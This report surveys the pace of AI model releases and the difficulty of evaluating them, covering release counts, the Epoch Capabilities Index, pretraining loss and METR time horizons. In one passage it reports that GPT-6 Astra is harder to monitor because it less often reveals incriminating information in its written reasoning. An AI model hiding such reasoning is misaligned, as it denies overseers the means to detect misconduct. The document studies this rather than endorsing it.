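# Keeping pace with new AI models: gaps in understanding and evaluation

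## Who has to keep pace, and with what

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind a growing share of the software that writes code and answers customers' questions. Developers replace these models every few weeks or months, and finding out what a model can do usually takes longer. A hospital that wants trial evidence, or a bank that wants to know whether its software still works as intended, may not finish testing a model before its developer replaces it. Do the people who depend on these models fall behind, and if so, how far and why?

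### One line of models and its names

A *model generation* is a main release that replaces or outranks the developer's previous one. OpenAI's examples include GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.6 (9 July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra "takes over from GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of its range".

A generation often includes more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces three: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI released GPT-6 in stages. Its *Changelog* lists Astra first, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna nineteen days later, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that. The claim that "GPT-6 can do this" is therefore vague, because it doesn't specify which model.

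A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version of a model. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-4o* lists three, from May, August and November 2024, so that a customer can lock in one version and keep its behaviour the same. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot without the customer changing anything. An alias does not always point to the newest snapshot. The alias "gpt-4o" points to the August one, although the November one is newer. The model behind the alias "chat-latest" does change. OpenAI introduced that alias on 28 May 2026 and updated the model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A program that called "chat-latest" throughout that period ran on four versions in under five months, with no change to its own code.

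You can't tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *Model IDs and versioning* that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights (the numbers that training produces) constant, but it sometimes changes the safety classifiers and other systems around them, which can shift the model's behaviour slightly. A larger change followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. Both models had an image-encoding bug that made them worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI fixed it three days later and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

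A *successor* is the later model in the same line, but it can be hard to identify. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. But OpenAI plans to shut GPT-4o down for programmers on 14 January 2027, and its retirement schedule lists GPT-6 Luna as the recommended replacement. GPT-4o was once the company's flagship, while Luna is at the cheap end of its range and costs $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of words), compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. The answer to "what comes after GPT-4o?" therefore depends on whether the person asking wants the next model OpenAI built or the one that will take over their workload.

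The last term is *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests, behaviour and risks at release. It is often the first detailed evidence outsiders have about a model, and it keeps changing. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI clarified how to interpret the alignment tests, corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations it had misconfigured, and updated some of the other tests. The card also warns that its scores are generally not directly comparable with those in older cards, because the graders, datasets and policies have changed. Comparing scores across several years of system cards will therefore not give a reliable trend.

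### Five groups with different questions

A *user* has to know which of a model's answers to check and which jobs to hand over to it. Much of this knowledge comes from experience, which takes time to build. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* treats it as a standing rule that the worst day to evaluate a new model is the day it comes out. Users of the ChatGPT app may also get less warning than programmers when a model changes. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name.

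An *organisation* has to decide whether to switch, which involves more than comparing quality because a new model can reject requests that the old one accepted. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not allow custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is. OpenAI advises running representative requests through both models and comparing outputs, speed and cost before switching. With several suppliers, this becomes substantial work. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first week of September 2026, and IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by CNBC, described chief executives and IT managers devoting a lot of time and resources to comparing prices and abilities.

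*Evaluators*, including government institutes, independent testers and the developers' own safety teams, have to establish what a model can do and whether it is safe. Results from older models are a particularly poor substitute for testing the new one. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with suitable tools and access it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Even a sound study of Sol, finished in August, would not have shown that Astra had reached the higher level.

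*Researchers* often want to draw conclusions about "AI" but can only test particular models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) defines the "publication elicitation gap" as the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would take it to be about. Because of this gap, even an accurate paper can mislead. Researchers also need the model they test to stay the same. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for "a dated snapshot whose behavior won't change out from under published results", because the fast, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 had none.

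*Rival developers* need to know where the frontier is, that is, which models are the most capable publicly available at a given date. They have the staff and computers to find out, but published results help them less than one might expect. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, so readers cannot tell whether a score is good. Rival developers are also the only group here that sets the pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in that September week that all the developers were speeding up, partly because people were coming back from their summer holidays.

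### Three gaps that often go under one name

People who complain that understanding lags behind AI may mean any of three problems. It helps to distinguish them because solving one may not solve the others.

The *measurement gap* is the inability to measure a model, or at least to measure the part that matters. It can exist on release day, even if every expert is available to help. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests from the Astra card because recent models saturate them, meaning they score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. On another set of tests, which checks whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts, which leaves almost no room to show whether the next model is better. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for building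 meaningful tests at the frontier.

The *evidence gap* arises when the tests work but the results describe older models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an audit of 1,845 publications that compare language models, found that the models had a median age of 474 days when the studies appeared online. The problem is acute in medicine. Newer models replace older ones every few quarters, while clinical evidence takes years, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026).

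The *use gap*, usually called capability overhang, is the difference between what a model can do and what people do with it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI systems into their work, that productivity effects take time to appear, and that researchers then need more time to collect the data. This last delay adds to the evidence gap, which is one reason people so often confuse the two gaps.

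If every developer stopped releasing models tomorrow, the evidence gap would shrink as studies in progress came out, but the measurement gap would remain until somebody wrote harder tests. The use gap might take longest to close. A reader commenting on the article by Bengio and colleagues, who credited the point to the management scholar Ethan Mollick, argued that building existing models into ordinary work would bring enormous gains even with no further development.

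Organisations can also adopt new models quickly but be slow to understand them. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported figures from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, showing that most of its AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. The median in the research literature is 474 days. The two populations differ, and Vercel's customers are probably quicker than most organisations, but there can be very little published research on the models they run. The traffic data show that these customers switched promptly, but not whether they understand the models they switched to.

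### Why old results are not a safe minimum

When a new model has not yet been studied, studies of its predecessor are a poor guide to the minimum it can do on any particular ability. It is often reasonable to guess that a later GPT model will do at least as well as GPT-4o on average, but it may still be worse at some tasks.

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven image-capable models on pictures whose subject emerges only from the arrangement of the parts. For one of the twelve tasks, the researchers redrew photographs of animals as grids of text symbols, so that the animal's shape shows only in the density of the symbols. GPT-4o correctly named the animal in 47.35% of 321 such pictures and GPT-5.1 in 44.55%, but GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.93% (three pictures).

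| Share of images recognised | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals drawn in text symbols | 47.35% | 44.55% | 0.93% |
| Mean of all twelve tasks | 21.55% | 22.25% | 15.57% |
| Ordinary animal photographs | 79.38% | 78.63% | 79.88% |

The bottom row is troubling for anyone who relies on a general check, because the three models perform almost identically on ordinary photographs, with GPT-5.5 marginally the best. The decline was also uneven. GPT-5.5 beat both older models at reading phrases split between an object and its shadow, and at recognising people in abstract portraits.

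The 0.93% figure comes from a test in which Pu and colleagues queried each model once per picture, limited the reply to 1,024 tokens, and gave credit only for naming the animal. A model that accurately described a grid of symbols but did not name the animal would score zero. A model that reasons at length might also reach the token limit before answering, though GPT-5.5 had no such trouble with ordinary photographs under the same limit. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 did far worse under these conditions, but weaker evidence that it cannot recognize the animals under any. A customer whose software works under similar conditions would still be affected, even if the model could recognize the animals under others.

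Google's models show the same pattern as OpenAI's. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognition of text with missing strokes rose from 40.95% to 78.10%, but recognition of mirrored text fell from 34.11% to 0.93%.

Developers have acknowledged for years that this can happen. In a 2023 passage that a customer quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI wrote that a new release had improved on most measures but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and gave this as its reason for letting customers stay on a fixed version. A new version can also be worse in ways that matter for safety. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more resistant to misuse, but harder to monitor because it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, one of the places overseers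 look for signs of misconduct. GestaltBench shows only that findings about one version may not hold for the next. How often they do hold, and how large this *version drift* tends to be, are empirical questions.

### The case for ignoring most releases

None of this proves that people need to keep up with every model. Perhaps most releases are small changes, and understanding the few important ones is enough.

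A fair amount of evidence supports this view. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after more than a year of anticipation, the programmer Simon Willison called it very competent and happily made it his default, but wrote that it "doesn't feel like a dramatic leap ahead" of other models. Many customers seem content to stay below the frontier. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, reported that spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off because cheaper models did the work well enough, and the headline of The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* suggests a similar trend. This is consistent with Vercel's figures if customers move quickly to new, cheap models. Marketing may account for some of the apparent speed. Zhen Lu, head of the AI company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and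 that there was so much hype that companies had to keep making noise.

This seems basically right for a person with a settled task and a model that does it well, and they can sensibly skip most releases. They can't do so indefinitely, because developers retire old models. GPT-5, for example, shuts down for programmers on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. Skipping releases also depends on somebody knowing which ones matter, and version numbers don't show that and average scores may not either. GPT-5.5 looks like a minor update to GPT-5.1 when tested on ordinary photographs, but like a different system on pictures made of symbols. Users can leave most of the sorting to others, but evaluators have to test a release before anyone can say it was safe to ignore.

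## Measuring how fast models change

Published figures for the pace of AI vary widely, and most of them measure different things. Depending on the source, a major new model appears every eight days or every month, and progress has sped up by a factor of two or seven. Anyone deciding how often to retest needs to know which figure applies to them.

### Days between releases

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. The count covers seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot) and treats models that one developer launches on the same day as a single release. The table gives the average gap in days.

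| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The industry figure is much shorter because developers' release rates add together. If one developer releases a model every 29 days and another every 35, a new model arrives about every 16 days, though neither developer is working faster. Adding five more developers shortens the gap to eight days.

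Segreto therefore calls the industry figure largely a composition effect. This explains why the industry gap is shorter than any one company's, but it explains much less of the change since 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the industry gap shrank by a factor of 3.6, OpenAI's by 2.9 and Anthropic's by 4. If new entrants had caused most of the speed-up, the gaps at these two established companies would have shrunk far less than the industry's.

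Segreto's figure is one blogger's count, and it appears to miss at least one model. It includes no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, although Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a dated list of models. On that list, the same seven developers made 26 launches between 1 January and 16 July 2026, or one every 7.6 days, which supports Segreto's figure. By 13 August, where the list ends, the average for the year was one every 6.8 days. Including the list's six other developers, among them Alibaba and Mistral, shortens the average to 4.4 days, so the result depends on which developers are counted. Even this count is too low, because Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores on benchmarks (standard tests that many models take).

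How often a single company releases models also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's launches on Epoch AI's list, from February to 9 July 2026, came 31 days apart on average. Excluding launches of only small or fast models (GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, and GPT-5.5 Instant), the average gap was 51 days. Three GPT-6 launches followed in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were available by 18 November, according to overfeed.news, the news site that published *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI therefore had four launches in the 132 days after 9 July, or one every 33 days, but one every 66 days if only Astra models count.

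OpenAI's gap did not halve again on either count in the second half of 2026. This casts doubt on projections of daily releases, which Segreto puts at around 2029 or 2030 for the industry as a whole. Segreto also gives a good reason to doubt them: part of the last halving came from developers switching from annual flagships to frequent smaller updates, which they can only do once.

A customer who uses only Claude can therefore expect a new model about once a month. The eight-day figure applies to people who have to track every developer's models, such as evaluators and anyone who buys from several suppliers.

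### The size of each step

Counting releases gives a minor update the same weight as a breakthrough. Between 10 June and 13 August 2026, developers released twenty of the models on Epoch AI's list, and none beat the score Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June. Measuring how much models improve requires a scale that covers both old and new models. Raw benchmark scores can't provide one, because recent models saturate the old tests and nobody ran the old models on many of the new tests.

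The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of school and university exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the version it used for a related index of mathematical ability, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

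1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance and a model two units better has an 88% chance. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the observed results. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks.

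This lets Epoch AI compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the models are, which in turn shows how much harder C is than A. A model that took only A can then be compared with one that took only C. The estimates are less certain for models with few scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

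A ten-point gain on the ECI may represent different amounts of ability at different points on the scale. A post titled *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because of how the scale is built. "Twice as fast" on the ECI therefore means twice as many points a year, and the practical difference might be larger or smaller.

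With that caveat, Epoch AI reports that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models* (models that work through a problem in writing before answering), the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Thirteen reasoning models set a record between then and June 2026. On average, each new record came 53 days after the last and added about two points.

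A two-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The previous record was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, with almost the same interval. The index is therefore good for measuring progress over a year, but poor for telling whether this month's model is better than last month's.

### When did progress speed up?

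An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, dated the acceleration to 8 April 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year before the bend to 15.5 after it. Resampling the data gave 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

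The date is odd if reasoning models caused the change, because even the end of that range falls before the first of them came out. The date is probably early because the fit requires the two lines to meet. Epoch AI's later work fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts nearly five points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. Lines that have to meet can't show a jump, so the steeper one has to start early. Extended backwards, the two separate lines cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. The speed-up probably wasn't caused by an event in April 2024.

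The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for when the acceleration began. Epoch AI's April 2026 report found acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, and METR's *time horizon*. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had merely made progress look faster. When a developer splits one large release into several small ones, a chart with one point per release gains points even if ability rises no faster. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with a value for every day, taken from a line drawn between releases, and its main conclusions held.

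The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. These measures don't establish that models have been improving twice as fast as before at tasks such as summarising case notes.

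The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The post on scales argues that developers and test-makers respond to each other, so the two measures may share a measurement error. This is possible, but the argument would be more persuasive if the post explained what the error is.

As with release counts, the industry trend can hide what happens at single companies, so a customer of one company can see a sudden change that barely shows in the trend. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this reasonably well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026, although these rates depend a good deal on the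 dates chosen. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's research has accelerated in the past year, mostly because of AI itself.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Benchmarks measure finished models. Developers also measure how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, but they rarely publish the results. OpenAI published such results on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that publishing them would let competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

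The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token in a text it has not seen, then averaging the results. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached about 0.76, according to overfeed.news. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

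OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the old one. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

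Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives some reasons for caution about the 13 points. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have affected the scores. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

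Even if the curve is accurate, the speed-up may be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. Anthropic's own record, which it published on 4 December, gives this some support. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR points out that it had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, as Techkoll reports. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI was partly catching up. But the two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

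Loss and the ECI also differ on when progress sped up, so anyone who followed only one of them would have missed a large change that showed up on the other. According to Mowshowitz, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher. Loss then fell sharply in 2026, but METR found no matching break in the ECI.

Part of the reason is that loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of basing limits on AI development on loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This explains why loss did not reflect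 the progress of 2024 and 2025, but not why the ECI shows no break in 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that the balance between this ability and predicting text has varied across OpenAI's models. A model that uses extra text well would then score higher on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changed.

The ECI is more relevant than loss to people who use models, because it measures finished models on tasks. Loss may be more useful as an early warning, but outsiders get it only when a developer publishes it.

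### How much of this can one team test?

Suppose a team needs 14 days to test a model, tests one at a time, and never stops. If a new model is released every 8 days, the team can test at most 8/14 of them, or 57%. In general, the largest share a team can test is the time between releases divided by the time per test, up to 100%.

If the team tests every release in order, its queue will keep growing. After a year it will have tested 26 of about 46 models, and the next one in the queue will be five months old. It would do better to skip some models so that it can test newer ones.

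The limit depends heavily on which models are chosen. The table uses the 2026 averages for the two companies and the 53-day average for record-setting models, and it includes a slower team that needs 60 days per model.

| Which releases the team tests | Average gap | Most it can cover at 14 days each | Most it can cover at 60 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 8 days | 57% | 13% |
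| Anthropic only | 29 days | 100% | 48% |
| OpenAI only | 35 days | 100% | 58% |
| Record-setting models only | 53 days | 100% | 88% |

Releases come in clusters, so these percentages assume that a team can start on a new model late if it is still working on the previous one. Anthropic twice released models 12 days apart in the first half of 2026, and each time the faster team would have started on the second model two days late. Record-setting models are easier to keep up with. The thirteen were released at least 16 days apart, so the faster team could have finished each one before the next came out. It would have been busy only about a quarter of the time.

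The drawback is that the models that set records are often not the ones people use. Ten of the thirteen record-setting models came from OpenAI, and five of those were its costlier "Pro" versions. None came from a Chinese developer. A team following this rule would also have skipped GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship for eight weeks, because it scored 1.4 points below the record, a difference well within the margin of error.

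## When a test can no longer measure the newest model

A team with enough staff to test every new model still needs tests that the model can fail. Recent models score close to the maximum on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, and a gap of a point or two between new models may be noise. Developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

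MMLU took about four years to saturate, and newer tests often take less. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human help (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks useless.

METR's time horizon has run into problems, even though it should last longer than an exam because it puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of many hours on one scale. These problems are unusually easy to study because METR publishes its data and its mistakes.

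### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it mainly uses an expert's estimate.

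The model then makes six independent attempts at each task (another METR document gives eight as typical), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve for its capabilities index, but with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. A computer searches for the h and β that best match the passes and fails.

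For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is a little over one hour, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on a task that takes a person an afternoon.

People often misread the number in other ways. It describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI agent works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than the human did. That human is also closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. And the 50% chance is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed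 results on the rest.

### Too few long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. The version of the suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

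Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 too noisy to take literally, because the model passed too many of the test's tasks. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Cotra reports, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few consistent failures, a horizon of 12 hours and one of 50 hours fit the results almost equally well.

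METR estimates the uncertainty by resampling. It draws a new set of task families, tasks and attempts at random from the ones it has, fits the curve again, and repeats the process many times to see how much the estimate changes. The table compares the resulting intervals. The figures for the first four models predate a small correction that METR made in March.

| Model | Time horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
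|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

Scores on an ordinary exam bunch near the top when it is saturated, but the estimates on METR's chart can keep rising. A reader who looks only at the dots could easily miss that the measurement is no longer reliable. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to roughly eight or 20 hours.

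Adding long tasks helps, but only temporarily. The January suite had 31 long tasks, up from 14 in its predecessor, which cut the last column's figure for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3. Three weeks later, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

The chart then gained no new points for months. METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon, and in October *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) still gave Mythos as the last point. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best-known measure of AI progress did not cover OpenAI's flagship. The test's ceiling may not be the only reason, since METR also says that it has limited staff and does not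 promise to cover every notable release.

### How much the analysis matters

When data are thin, how they are analysed matters more. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves, which made each curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further to the right, which gives a longer horizon. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Opus 4.6's horizon appears to have fallen from about 14.5 hours to 12.

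After the correction, METR examined how other reasonable choices would change its estimates. The results below are for Opus 4.6, or for recent models in general where METR gives only a range.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour estimate |
|---|---|
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Falls to 7.2 hours |
| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | Falls to 9 hours |
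| Fit a different kind of curve | Falls to as little as 8 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls to 10 or 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Falls to perhaps 8 hours, with large uncertainty |

The second row is strange because a model that does better on easy tasks should not get a lower score. This happens because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by being flatter everywhere. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 50% point moves left. The estimate for 12-hour work therefore depends partly on mistakes in tasks that take a person a few minutes.

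Almost all of the public tasks' effect comes from five machine learning research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 did much better on these than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores look legitimate. If they are, the drop to 7.2 hours is another sign that a few tasks can greatly affect the result.

All the changes in the table lower the estimate, but the true figure isn't necessarily lower, because there is also an error in the other direction and nobody has shown which is larger. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. METR's own correction lowers horizons because the tasks with the longest recorded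 lengths are probably the ones METR has most overestimated.

The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. An error that makes every horizon twice as long as it should be leaves the doubling time unchanged. But the doubling time does depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR changed the suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% while that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%.

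Nguyen and Fithian found another problem, this time with shorter tasks. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with how long the task takes people. The two rise together over most of the range, but difficulty for AI hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the trend is exponential. But a tenfold increase on METR's chart doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement, which is a problem for a measure whose main attraction is that people can understand its units.

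### The scale after November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR extended the range of its tests with a new suite that has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

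This is faster than well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. In April, Lee calculated that models would be able to do week-long tasks sometime in 2027 if the horizon doubled every six or seven months.

METR got the extra range by relying more on guesswork. Faisal reports that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In the old suite, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the new ones are about as good, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anything from 10 to 160. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would not. METR could check its old estimates only on tasks that someone had been timed completing, so the accuracy of estimates for week-long work is largely unknown.

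The open-ended tasks have a different strength in that models still fail them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks can therefore still measure improvement, though perhaps not much. A year earlier METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 4.5, "borderline above the bar". There are also few such tasks, and people have to mark the answers by hand.

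### What a harder test costs

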